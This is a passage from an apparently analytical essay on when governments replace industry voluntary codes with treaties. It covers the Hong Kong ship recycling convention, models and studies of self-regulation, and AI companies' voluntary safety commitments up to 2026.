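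Article 5.3 has not kept the industry away from governments. A group of Brazilian parliamentarians and tobacco-sector representatives travelled to the 2025 conference but could not get into the sessions. The sector's representatives met Brazil's ambassador in Geneva several times instead, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Interference around COP 11 & MOP 4*. Global Issues' *Public Health Besieged by Industry Interference* (2025) reports that governments still name industry interference as the biggest barrier to tobacco control. A campaigners' index of 100 governments that year found that many fell short of the article's requirements.

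## Ship recycling: from an industry code to the Hong Kong Convention, 1999–2026

Shipowners, unlike cigarette companies, supported the treaty that followed their voluntary code. In August 2001, a group made up mostly of shipping associations published the Industry Code of Practice on Ship Recycling, which told owners how to prepare an old ship for scrapping. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) used parts of the code in its voluntary guidelines in 2003, and governments adopted the Hong Kong Convention in 2009. The convention took another 16 years to enter into force, largely because the few countries that break up most of the world's ships had to join first.

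### How yards break up ships

Steel makes up roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the weight of a tanker or bulk carrier, so yards pay owners for old ships and resell the metal and equipment. According to *The Hong Kong Convention*, a chapter in a series on maritime law, India, Bangladesh and Pakistan broke up more than 80 per cent, by tonnage, of the larger ships scrapped in the years after 2004. China, Turkey and some European states could dismantle ships in dry docks, at piers or on hard slipways, but they had a small share of the market.

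Most South Asian yards use a method called beaching. They run the ship aground on a tidal mudflat, where workers cut it apart, and the tide can carry oil and paint fragments out to sea. By one estimate, a very large crude oil tanker could contain up to 9 tonnes of asbestos and 1,820 cubic metres of oil sludge. Falls, fires, explosions and falling steel killed workers. A medical report to India's Supreme Court found that 16 per cent of the workers who handled asbestos at Alang, the country's main shipbreaking beach, were at serious risk of mesothelioma, a cancer. But the yards also provided jobs and cheap steel, and even Greenpeace did not propose closing them.

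### From the code to the convention

Norway raised ship recycling at the IMO in 1998 and made a formal proposal in February 1999. The shipping associations set up their working group that year, so the prospect of regulation may have encouraged them to write a code. They don't seem to have meant it to prevent a treaty, since the group's chairman, Chris Horrocks of the International Chamber of Shipping, called the code a first step and said he wanted to continue talks with governments, according to Marine Link's *Ship Recycling Code Launched in London* (2001). The group included the International Transport Workers' Federation, a trade union body, but no shipbreaking companies.

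The code called for owners to clean a ship's tanks so workers could enter them and use cutting torches safely, and to list the hazardous materials on board. It placed no duties on the yards. Horrocks said the shipping industry could not determine conditions there, though owners chose which yards to sell to.

The IMO's guidelines of December 2003 drew on the industry code and on separate yard guidelines from the International Labour Organization and the Basel Convention, a 1989 treaty on trade in hazardous waste. In July 2005, 19 months later, the IMO's environment committee decided that the rules should be binding. Governments adopted the Hong Kong International Convention for the Safe and Environmentally Sound Recycling of Ships in May 2009.

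That October, the shipping associations issued BIMCO's *Guidelines on Transitional Measures for Shipowners Selling Ships for Recycling*, which claimed that their 2001 code was the basis for many of the convention's principles. This is true of the rules on preparing ships, but the convention also requires yards to train workers, plan for emergencies and obtain government authorisation, none of which the code called on them to do.

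The associations called for early ratification. The treaty would cost owners something, but yards would have to pay for the most expensive changes. It could also help owners who wanted to use better yards, which paid less for ships than South Asian yards did. An owner who chose a better yard therefore earned less from the sale than a less careful competitor would.

The transitional guidelines effectively replaced the code. They advised shipowners to start listing hazardous materials and to write the convention's requirements into their sale contracts before any law required them to.

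### The inventory of hazardous materials

The code's inventory was a form for owners to complete on a ship's last voyage. At the launch, Horrocks also suggested a "green passport" for new ships, an up-to-date record of their materials throughout their working lives.

The 2003 guidelines combined the two ideas. Their Green Passport was to stay with the ship from owner to owner, and it contained a three-part inventory of the ship's structure and equipment, its operational waste, and its stores. The IMO (2004) stated that it had based its model inventory on Annex 2 of the industry code. The convention dropped the name but kept the three parts and made the inventory compulsory (Centre for International Law, *2009 Hong Kong International Convention*, 2009). The ship's flag state, or a body it authorises, must verify the inventory. New ships need one from the start, while existing ships have until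 June 2030, or until they go for recycling if that is sooner.

Suppose a tanker built in 1998 has asbestos around the steam pipes in its engine room. Under the 2001 code, its owner would have recorded this only when the ship was about to be scrapped, perhaps without the original plans. Under the convention, the owner must keep an inventory of the asbestos's location and approximate quantity while the tanker is still in service, and update it if a refit removes some. Before the ship is recycled, the owner adds the sludge in the tanks and the chemicals in the storerooms. The yard then uses the inventory to write a recycling plan for that ship. If the yard can't handle the asbestos, the owner has to find one that can.

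European Union law made the inventory compulsory well before the convention did. According to IMCA (2020), an association of marine contractors, ships flying an EU flag and foreign ships calling at EU ports had to carry one from 31 December 2020.

### Three conditions for entry into force

Article 17 set three conditions, followed by a wait of 24 months:

- At least 15 states had to join.
- Their merchant fleets had to make up at least 40 per cent of the world's gross tonnage.
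- Their combined maximum annual recycling volume in the preceding ten years had to equal at least 3 per cent of their own fleets' tonnage.

The third condition counted ships that yards had actually broken up, although it is often described as a test of recycling capacity. It also became harder to meet as more shipping states joined. If the world fleet measured 1,000 million gross tons, states with 400 million tons would meet the second condition and would need a recycling volume of 12 million tons to meet the third. If another state with 200 million tons and no yards then joined, the group would need 18 million.

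Very few countries could supply such volumes. In 2025, a quiet year, Indian yards recycled 2.99 million gross tons, or 35.4 per cent of the world total, according to Hindustan Times' *India should answer European Parliament's objection on Alang with verifiable standards*. This implies a world total of about 8.4 million, less than the 12 million in the example. The states therefore had to rely on earlier, busier years, which would eventually fall outside the ten-year period. Yards broke up only 321 ships in 2025, down from more than 1,000 a year a decade earlier.

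The condition had a practical purpose, since a duty to use authorised yards would not work if too few yards could qualify. It also gave the main recycling states, most of them developing countries, power over when the convention took effect. The tonnage requirement in the liner convention had given the rich shipping states similar power.

### What India and Bangladesh gained and feared

India joined the convention in 2019, bringing the large recycling volume that most shipping states lacked. The conditions for taking effect were still not met until June 2023, when Bangladesh and Liberia, which has one of the largest ship registries, joined. After the required 24-month wait, the convention took effect on 26 June 2025.

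Both recycling states had a commercial reason to join. Shipowners from member states must use authorised yards in member states, as IMO's *Hong Kong Convention* explains, so a recycling country that stayed out could lose much of its business. The terms were also fairly lenient, since the convention doesn't ban beaching and lets each government authorise its own yards. It provides for training and technology assistance to states that ask, but creates no fund to pay for this.

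The main fear was cost. Mohammad Mohsin, president of the Bangladeshi shipbreakers' association, puts the investment at 1.5 to 2 billion taka (more than $10 million) per yard. Another yard owner says in The Business Standard's *Bangladesh ranks second globally with 17 IMO-authorised ship recycling yards* that the country's yards invested more than 20 billion taka in two years. India's government has helped yards pay for modernisation. It also gives shipowners who scrap vessels at approved Indian yards a credit worth about 40 per cent of the scrap value towards a new ship built in India.

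### Two treaties for one ship

NGO Shipbreaking Platform, a coalition of campaign groups, says the Hong Kong Convention "rubberstamps the current conditions". It reports that the UN's special rapporteur on toxics and most of the developing states in the Basel Convention have also criticised the treaty as too weak. The shipping associations defend it as the global standard, and BIMCO (2026) has urged European regulators to bring their rules closer to it. The associations have a good argument, because under the third condition a stricter treaty that India and Bangladesh refused to join might never have become binding.

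The convention's text confirms two of the critics' complaints. It does not ban beaching, and its definition of ship recycling excludes the processing or disposal of materials at separate sites. A yard could therefore remove asbestos safely and pass it to a dealer whom the convention doesn't cover. The campaigners say Indian yards may still legally resell asbestos from ships.

Critics also complain that owners can avoid the convention by re-registering a ship in a country outside it. This objection was stronger before the main recycling states joined. Yards in those states now need authorisation even to recycle ships registered outside the convention, and Article 3.4 forbids member states to treat such ships more favourably.

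The Basel Convention treats a ship as waste once its owner decides to scrap it, and requires an exporting state to notify the importing state before hazardous waste leaves. A later amendment bans such exports from OECD countries to developing countries. The amendment forbids sending a ship from Rotterdam to Bangladesh for scrapping, however good the yard is, whereas the Hong Kong Convention allows it if the yard is authorised. Owners can avoid the Basel rules by claiming that the ship is still trading when it leaves Europe.

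The Hong Kong Convention leaves states' duties under other treaties unchanged, so a state that has also joined the Basel Convention must comply with both. Bangladesh's interim government accepted this in 2025, over the shipbreakers' objections. On 29 September 2026, a committee under the next government decided that the country would leave the Basel Convention as far as shipbreaking was concerned, according to Prothom Alo's *Bangladesh to withdraw from global treaty on shipbreaking waste management*. Mohsin wanted only one treaty, and compared having both to having two doctors treat the same disease. Syeda Rizwana Hasan of the Bangladesh Environmental Lawyers Association replied that shipbreaking was a way of smuggling in rich countries' waste, and that the owners wanted to escape the treaty that could prove it. Bangladesh's decision would not release European states from their duties under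 the Basel Convention.

### The yards since June 2025

In January 2026 the IMO's list of authorised yards included 18 in Turkey and 17 in Bangladesh but none in India or Pakistan. According to Loosley's *Why are 110 certified Indian ship recycling yards frozen out by Brussels?* (2026), more than 110 Indian yards hold statements of compliance. But these certificates, which yards obtain privately, don't replace government authorisation. Pakistan did not pass a law to implement the convention until 2026.

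Bangladesh drafted rules that would let other yards keep working for up to two years on six-month permits if they took equivalent safety measures. Ahmed (2026), in *Bangladesh's Phased HKC Rollout Makes Sense*, defended this against critics who said it broke the rule against favourable treatment in Article 3.4. But that rule concerns ships from outside the convention. Article 6 is a more serious obstacle because it requires member states to ensure that yards recycling ships covered by the convention are authorised.

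The accident figures do not show that the yards have become safer:

| Place and period | Dead | Injured |
|---|---|---|
| South Asia, 2024 (255 ships) | 9 | 45 |
| South Asia, 2025 (214 ships) | 11 | 62 |
| Bangladesh, 26 June 2025 to 14 August 2026 | 15 | 81 |

The South Asian figures come from the NGO Shipbreaking Platform. IANS's *Rising accident rate exposes Bangladesh claim of 'green' shipbreaking yards* (2026) reported the Bangladesh figures, which come from a labour institute. The convention applied for only half of 2025. Governments in the region publish no accident data, so many cases probably go unrecorded. Better reporting could explain part of the increase. Nobody has comparable figures for the diseases that asbestos causes many years after exposure.

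The worst accident happened on 14 August 2026, when toxic gas killed workers inside a gas carrier at Ferdous Steel, one of the 17 authorised yards in Bangladesh. Schuler (2026), in *Nine Workers Killed at Hong Kong Convention-Certified Shipbreaking Yard in Bangladesh*, reported nine deaths, while campaigners reported ten in their headline. Under the convention, a space is safe to enter only if any toxic materials in the air are within permitted limits. Government inspectors had taken legal action against the yard over repeated safety failures a month before the accident, but it was still operating.

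In June 2026 heavy fuel oil leaked from another gas carrier at the Priya Blue yard in Alang. The company blamed an extremely high tide for pushing the ship into a crane barge and said it had responded immediately. Satellite images from the next day showed oil far beyond the yard, according to NGO Shipbreaking Platform's *Shipbreaking Quarterly Update #2* (2026). The group wants the IMO to ban beaching as part of its current review of the convention.

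### The European list

The European Union passed a stricter law in 2013, as the convention permits. Ships flying an EU flag may go only to yards on a European list, and those yards must handle hazardous materials on impermeable floors with drainage. The list has 41 yards, of which 30 are in the EU, Norway and Britain, ten in Turkey and one in the United States. Owners can avoid the law by changing a ship's flag before selling it, and most EU-owned ships are still scrapped in South Asia.

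Carl Schlyter, the European Parliament member who steered the law through, said it would encourage South Asian countries to invest in proper facilities. Some Indian yards have done so, and 35 have applied to join the EU list. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed admitting two yards at Alang, the first from South Asia. The Parliament objected on 25 November by 377 votes to 214, with 24 abstentions, according to PortNews' *European Parliament votes to keep two Indian shipbreaking yards off EU list*.

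Shipping associations had warned of a shortage of yards. Campaigners answered that the listed yards could already handle more than 2 million tonnes of ships a year, measured by their empty weight. That capacity may be less useful than the total suggests, because EU yards mostly take small vessels, dismantling 8 per cent of the world's recycled ships but only 2 per cent of the tonnage. Some opponents of the Indian yards have a commercial interest. European steelmakers want the scrap (SteelOrbis, *EUROFER warns Indian ship recycling yard approvals could undermine EU scrap supply*), and EU yards used less than 30 per cent of their capacity in 2025.

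A place on the European list does not guarantee safety either. In April 2026 a falling piece of metal killed a 65-year-old worker at a listed yard in Aliağa, Turkey's shipbreaking centre, the fourth fatal accident there in six months. The Parliament's vote on the Indian yards is not binding, and EU member states have yet to vote on the Commission's proposal.

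## Why and when governments replace a code

Shipowners supported the recycling treaty and cigarette companies resisted the tobacco one largely because of what each treaty would cost them. But whether governments make a treaty also depends on public pressure, the votes of the states that bear the harm, and governments' own reasons for preferring binding or nonbinding rules.

### What a code is worth to companies

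A simple model shows when pre-emption pays. Suppose a treaty would cost an industry r. The probability of a treaty is p if the companies do nothing and q if they adopt a code. The code costs c, but a treaty would supersede it, and the companies would then pay only for the treaty. They can expect to pay pr without a code and qr + (1 − q)c with one, so the code pays if

c < (p − q)r / (1 − q)

Suppose a treaty would cost companies 100, and its probability is 0.6 without a voluntary code and 0.2 with one. If companies pay for the code only when no treaty follows, it is worth adopting if it costs less than 50. A code costing 40 would lower their expected costs from 60 to 52. But if a determined majority of states wants a treaty almost regardless of what the companies do, the code might reduce the probability only to 0.5. The limit would then fall to 20, and the code costing 40 would raise expected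 costs to 70. In practice, companies start paying for a code before they know whether a treaty will follow. If they have to pay for it in either case, the limits fall to 40 and 10.

This model takes the drop from p to q as given, so an empty code works as well as a serious one if governments believe in it. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains the drop. In its model, consumers must bear the cost of political action to get regulation, and firms restrain themselves enough to make that action not worthwhile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that regulation is worth 100 to the public and a campaign for it costs 30. Without a code, the public campaigns and gains a net 70. If the companies adopt a code worth 75, regulation would add only 25, less than the cost of a campaign, so nobody campaigns. The public gets 75 instead of 70, and the companies may still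 pay less than they would have under regulation.

Maxwell and colleagues also found that firms cut their toxic releases when membership of conservation groups rose, which they took as a sign of a greater threat of regulation. This supports the first half of the argument, that a threat produces restraint, but does not show that the restraint prevented regulation. The gain to the public also depends on companies keeping their promises, as *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* points out, and may be smaller than the gain from regulation.

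A code can save companies money by delaying a treaty, even if it doesn't prevent one. In the model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. If a treaty would cost an industry 10 a year, a code that costs 4 a year and postpones the treaty for five years saves the companies 30.

Among the historical cases, the tanker owners' 2005 offer to pay more by contract fits best, because governments dropped their revision of the oil conventions in return for a real transfer of costs. The cigarette companies had the same motive, but their marketing standards added little to what national laws already required. The liner shipowners' 1971 code left out cargo shares, which the developing states wanted most. The 1976 OECD guidelines fit loosely, since governments wrote them. The first tanker schemes hardly fit, because the oil companies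 specified in their contract which treaty would end it.

If an industry has a code and no treaty, that does not prove the code pre-empted a treaty. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, studied schemes in which governments give modest technical help and good publicity to firms that meet environmental goals. Earlier models had treated these schemes as a cheap way to pre-empt regulation, but Lyon showed that they may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out an environmental tax. Private security may be a similar case, since the United States and the European members of the Human Rights Council voted against talks on binding rules. If the probability of a treaty is only 0.1 and a code halves it, adopting the code to avoid a treaty is worthwhile only if it costs no more than about 5% of what the treaty would cost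 the industry. Security companies that spend more than that probably have another motive, such as winning contracts.

### Experiments on support for regulation

Companies can pre-empt a treaty only if their code weakens other people's demand for one. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested experimentally how firms' voluntary environmental programmes affect three groups that ask for environmental regulation: voters, activists reached through the bird-conservation group Audubon, and government officials. Relatively modest programmes reduced all three groups' support for much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

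Later work supports the main finding but suggests that people consider the quality of a promise. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* describes an experiment with a nationally representative sample of 1,564 people, about 60 per cent of whom initially supported state intervention. Corporate self-regulation lowered that support, but only credible initiatives lowered it substantially. NRP 73's *Engaging in voluntary environmental action can be rewarding for firms* summarises a survey of 6,726 people in Germany and the United States, in which companies with better environmental records and more ambitious commitments won more support for a favourable political environment. These results don't contradict Malhotra and colleagues, because a modest promise can still be credible.

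The experiments help explain why the audited code that cigarette companies first planned would have been more dangerous to the treaty than the unaudited one they published. The finding about full participation fits the tanker owners' scheme, which came to cover nearly all tankers and, as the owners' insurers complained, gave states less reason to ratify. But the experiments measured reactions to environmental programmes over a short period, whereas treaty talks last for years and give opponents time to respond. *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* (Kolcava, 2022) used an experiment with 2,112 people to study whether public support for regulation restrains companies, and concluded that short-run shifts in that support were unlikely to do so. If public opinion has so little influence on companies in one country, it probably has even less on a treaty between many countries.

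### Companies that want their rivals bound

A company that follows a code may lose business to outsiders that don't. It gains from a treaty if those losses are greater than the treaty's extra cost. Suppose ten firms make the same product and seven of them follow a code. The three outsiders save money and undercut the members, each of which loses $4 million a year in profit. A treaty would end that loss by putting the outsiders under the same rules. It would also add $3 million a year to each member's costs, mostly for inspections and paperwork, so each member would be $1 million a year better off. If there were only one outsider and each member lost $1 million a year, the members would rather keep the code.

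The result depends on which of the outsiders' governments join the treaty. If the treaty binds only half of the outsiders' business, it recovers $2 million for each member at a cost of $3 million, and the members no longer want it. Members can also leave the code, which increases the pressure on those that stay. The code may then collapse before governments agree on a treaty.

Companies may also want binding rules in order to gain an advantage over competitors, not just to recover their losses. Innes and Sam (2008) include the hope of bringing about tighter standards that raise rivals' costs among the possible reasons for voluntary cuts in pollution. A company that has already paid for cleaner equipment can gain from a rule that forces its competitors to buy the same. The public may benefit whichever motive the company has, but a company seeking an advantage has a reason to ask for the rules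 it already meets.

The oil companies' scheme is the clearest example of the outsider problem, since the owners of about a fifth of oil cargoes paid nothing towards it. European pesticide exporters probably had a similar reason to want a binding agreement after 1992, when Community law bound them but not their competitors elsewhere. Shipowners who used better recycling yards earned less from an old ship than those who used worse ones. The United States proposed a bribery treaty in 1976 out of the same concern, but other governments took two decades to share it. Cigarette companies had no such problem, because their largest rivals had helped write the code. Liner conferences lost cargo to outsiders, but the 1974 convention did not bind outsiders, so it gave the conferences nothing in return for its restrictions.

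### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's experience casts doubt on the outsider explanation's assumption that a code burdens its members. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care in October 1989, five years after the Bhopal disaster. In the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30 to 14 per cent, and people who did not live near a plant did not distinguish one company from another. Every member of the association had to accept ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to reduce waste but did not specify by how much. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled any of them for failing.

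*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary code, with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. It used emissions reported to the US Environmental Protection Agency by 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. Only 130 firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, counting a pound of the most dangerous as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

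The companies that joined tended to be larger and better known, and they polluted more than others in the same line of business. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members. This gap was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for fixed differences between companies, so there is little evidence that the programme helped and only weak evidence that it made members worse. Emissions across the industry, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. The improvement sped up after 1990, but mainly among non-members. One possible reason is that the programme drew the attention of campaigners and regulators to the companies outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully and so looked dirtier than they were.

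Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, draws on earlier work to discuss three problems for industry codes. Companies outside the code can benefit from the industry's better reputation without paying for it (free riding). Poor performers have the most reason to join, because membership helps hide their poor performance (adverse selection). Members can relax their efforts if nobody checks (moral hazard). A treaty that extends the code to outsiders solves only the first problem. Companies that signed a code without changing anything are also at little competitive disadvantage to outsiders, so they have little reason to want a treaty. Support for binding rules may therefore indicate that a code has started to cost its members money.

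By 2002 the industry had replaced Responsible Care's old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later argued, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes discipline their members through campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and often use third parties to check compliance. American nuclear power operators had such a programme. Their association could report a plant to the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown after one such report. Governments can therefore strengthen a code without replacing it if they already have a regulator with power over the companies, but few international industries have such a regulator.

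### Disasters and public pressure

A disaster can make a treaty more likely whether or not companies adopt a code. A higher probability of a treaty without a code makes the code worth more to companies, while a higher probability with one makes it worth less. In the first model, a code was worth up to 50. If a disaster raises the probability of a treaty without a code from 0.6 to 0.8 and leaves the probability with one at 0.2, the code is worth up to 75. But if people also stop trusting the industry, so that the code only lowers the probability to 0.7, the limit falls to about 33. Companies therefore have the most reason to write a code soon after a disaster, provided that the public still believes them.

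Industries write codes even when they are not trusted. In a chapter published by the National Academies, Jennifer Nash found that American trade associations imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that citizens and governments thought lacked self-control, could not be trusted or were inherently unsafe.

The historical cases show that disasters affect the timing of agreements more than their legal form. The Torrey Canyon spill led to both voluntary schemes and treaties. Bhopal added urgency to a voluntary pesticide code and led to Responsible Care, but the pesticide treaty came 14 years later for other reasons. The 2007 Baghdad shooting drew attention to private security companies, which signed a code, but governments have not yet made a treaty to regulate them. The Amoco Cadiz spill led to treaty amendments that never took effect. Governments made the liner and tobacco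 treaties without a sudden disaster, although lawsuits had exposed tobacco companies' papers shortly before the tobacco talks began.

Campaigners can also pressure companies directly. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* predicts that, without an active regulator, firms will regulate themselves to avoid a boycott or end one. Nestlé's promise in 1984 to follow the World Health Organization's baby formula code fits this prediction well. Boycotts work best against companies that sell under a familiar name, so they would have been little use against liner conferences or shipbreaking yards.

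### States that bear the harm

Governments have more reason to want binding rules if their people suffer the harm while companies from other countries take the profits. Most developing states were in this position in the liner talks, as were many in the talks on pesticides. In the first model, a large group of such states keeps the probability of a treaty high whatever the companies offer. The 72 votes for the liner convention are the best example. The African and South-East Asian groups that wanted a full ban on tobacco advertising played a similar part.

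The explanation applies to rich countries as well as poor ones. The Torrey Canyon spill harmed Britain and France, which could call an urgent meeting without a coalition. Britain also had a large merchant fleet, so harm can matter more to a government than ship ownership, even in a shipping country.

Conflicting interests, procedural rules and too few members can limit what such states achieve. Some have interests on both sides. Malawi depended on tobacco exports, Liberia registered other countries' tankers, and several Latin American crop exporters now block pesticides from the Rotterdam Convention's list. The UN commission on transnational corporations worked by consensus, which gave the companies' home states a veto. Baby formula rules won a larger majority in 1981 than the liner convention had, but their supporters had already settled for a non-binding recommendation. The liner convention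 was binding, but it could not take effect until enough shipowning states joined.

Powerful states can also avoid an opposing majority by negotiating elsewhere. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, argue that the United States and the European Union can use their market power to play smaller countries off against each other, including in bilateral talks. The spread of investment treaties after 1980 fits this description. Smaller states can look for a friendlier forum too. Governments or companies that lost in the negotiations may still have power over how the rules are carried out at home.

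### Binding and nonbinding rules

The legal scholar Kenneth Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal asked in 2000 which legal form suits which problem. They treated legal force as a matter of degree that depends on how precise the rules are, how far they oblige states, and how much power they delegate to a third party such as a court. "Hard" law scores high on all three, and "soft" law is weaker on at least one. In the clearest cases of hard law, states gain credible promises from one another. Soft law is easier to agree on, lets states learn when nobody knows how the rules will work, intrudes less on sovereignty, and helps states with different aims compromise.

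The three dimensions help describe the cases because the word "binding" covers very different texts. The liner convention was precise and obligatory, but its conciliators could only make recommendations. The tobacco convention's rule on protecting policy from the industry is obligatory but so imprecise that the parties needed guidelines to apply it. The 1989 pesticide procedure was voluntary but set out exact steps and deadlines, and the UN agencies ran much of it.

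Abbott and Snidal's account fits the pesticide case best, because governments could try out a procedure before making it compulsory. It also fits the oil conventions, since victims of a spill needed claims that courts would enforce. Norway objected on grounds of sovereignty in 1972, complaining that a liner treaty would force it to order shipowners about. The World Health Organization's executive board chose a recommendation on baby formula because it hoped for a compromise that every state would accept.

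The account fits the UN code on transnational corporations less well. By the mid-1980s most negotiators assumed that the code would be voluntary, which should have made agreement easier, but they still failed to agree. They disagreed about who should gain, and making the code voluntary could not settle that. Abbott and Snidal were also comparing agreements between states. A company code can't contain a compromise between governments that had no part in writing it, which may be why the liner shipowners' text was of so little use to the delegates in Geneva.

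*Hard vs. Soft Law* criticises the wider literature for treating nonbinding rules as either a substitute for binding ones or a step towards them. Shaffer and Pollack argue that states often use one kind of rule against the other, especially where they disagree over who should benefit. Their main example is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified foods. Shaffer and Pollack expect binding and nonbinding rules to build on each other where the powerful states agree. The rules on oil spills and air crashes fit that pattern reasonably well. But the liner code and the convention were rivals from the start, and the OECD guidelines competed with a UN text that was itself likely to be nonbinding.

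### What a few chosen cases can show

The explanations overlap so much that the cases cannot separate them:

| Case | Disaster or scandal | Companies wanting rivals bound | States bearing the harm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liner shipping | None | No | Large majority | Treaty against a rival code |
| Oil spills | Torrey Canyon | Some oil companies | Included Britain and France | Treaties, then end of the codes |
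| Air crashes | No single one | Probably some airlines | United States pressed for change | Treaty close to the code's terms |
| Multinational companies | ITT in Chile | No | Majority, but consensus required | No UN code or treaty |
| Baby formula | None | No | Majority for a recommendation | Governments' code and national laws |
| Private security | Baghdad shooting | No sign of it | Majority for talks | Code, no treaty |
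| Pesticides | Bhopal | Probably some exporters | Majority | Treaty took over the consent procedure |
| Tobacco | None | No | Strong regional groups | Treaty despite a code |
| Ship recycling | None | Some careful owners | Divided | Treaty with industry support |

A disaster or scandal appears in two of the six cases that ended in a treaty and in two of the three that did not. Nine cases are too few to show whether disasters make treaties more or less likely, and several entries are matters of judgement. Whether Bhopal belongs in the pesticide row, for example, depends on how much weight one gives to an accident at a local factory. The cases are also not independent, since many of the same governments negotiated most of these texts and learned from earlier rounds.

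Choosing cases because they led to a treaty can be even more misleading. In a hypothetical set of 100 voluntary codes, 90 followed a disaster and ten did not. Governments replaced nine of the 90 and one of the ten with treaties. The rate was 10 per cent in both groups, so the disasters made no difference. Anyone who studied only the ten treaties would see that nine of the codes they replaced had followed a disaster, and would think disasters were decisive.

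Another risk is treating the cases that suggested a pattern as proof of it. The failure of the UN code, for example, suggests that developing states need a majority vote to get a treaty. But the World Health Assembly adopted the tobacco treaty unanimously, so seeking general agreement does not always prevent a treaty. A fair test would need codes that nobody had looked at when forming the idea, including obscure ones that never led to a treaty.

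Studying many companies doesn't remove the problem. King and Lenox had data on thousands of plants but warned that they had still studied a single case, because all the plants belonged to one industry with one programme. The country they studied also had unusually good public reporting on one of its most closely measured industries, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many others.

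A small number of cases can still disprove general claims. Liner shipping shows that governments can adopt a treaty without a disaster prompting it and over the objections of most of the industry's home states. The tanker schemes show that companies do not always write codes to prevent treaties. Documents written at the time can also reveal motives that a comparison of outcomes cannot, as they do for tobacco.

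## AI companies' voluntary commitments and the first binding rules, 2023 to December 2026

AI companies have mostly signed commitments that governments requested, whereas shipowners, oil companies and airlines mostly wrote their own codes. Between July 2023 and November 2026, AI companies accepted four sets of promises, none with legal force, about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. The European Union and a few American states have passed laws, but no international convention deals specifically with frontier models.

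### The White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had accepted eight commitments on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, as Wang, Huang and colleagues explain in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Unlike CRISTAL's contract, the commitments did not specify which rules would end them.

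The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, with help from outsiders, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect unreleased models from theft, reward people who reported flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, and publish each model's abilities and limits. The last two commitments, to research social risks and to help address problems such as climate change, were so general that it is hard to say what would break them.

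The July text applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released. A company a year behind the leaders could therefore have kept releasing new models without the commitments ever applying. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the threshold to the company's own most powerful model.

The White House set no penalty for breaking the AI companies' voluntary commitments and created no way to check whether the companies kept them. The Trump administration later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the commitments.

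### What the companies could show for their promises

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each in the commitments' own words, and scored all 16 companies on every one. They used only documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company received a point for each indicator its documents showed it had met.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent (equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple scored lowest, at 13 per cent. Apple had joined only five months before the cut-off, which may explain part of the gap. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, had the six highest scores.

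The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its owner's safeguards. The three indicators covered cybersecurity, a programme to detect threats from insiders, and limits on which staff have access. The average score was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia and Apple. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must have averaged a little over 50 per cent.

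A company that scored zero may still have protected its models. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and they have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail. Wang and colleagues also thought the commitment made little sense for signatories that hardly develop models themselves.

A high score does not prove that the commitments changed a company's behavior, because the study could not show what the company would have done without them. OpenAI and Anthropic might have tested their models for dangerous abilities anyway. AI safety has no equivalent of the emissions data that King and Lenox used to study Responsible Care. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be more precise, fit the kind of company that signs them, and require each company to report publicly on what it has done, for example after six months.

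### Seoul and the safety frameworks

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. The signatories included xAI, Mistral of France, Samsung, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China. No Chinese company has signed any of the other three texts. Governments also made promises at the summit, including a network for sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, according to the UK government.

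Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Each company had to state what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and promised not to develop or release a model it could not keep below that level.

This was the strictest promise in the four texts, but each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody could penalise it for ignoring them. Several signatories missed the deadline. Under the Seoul text, companies were also expected to update their frameworks, so a company could weaken its framework without clearly breaking the commitments.

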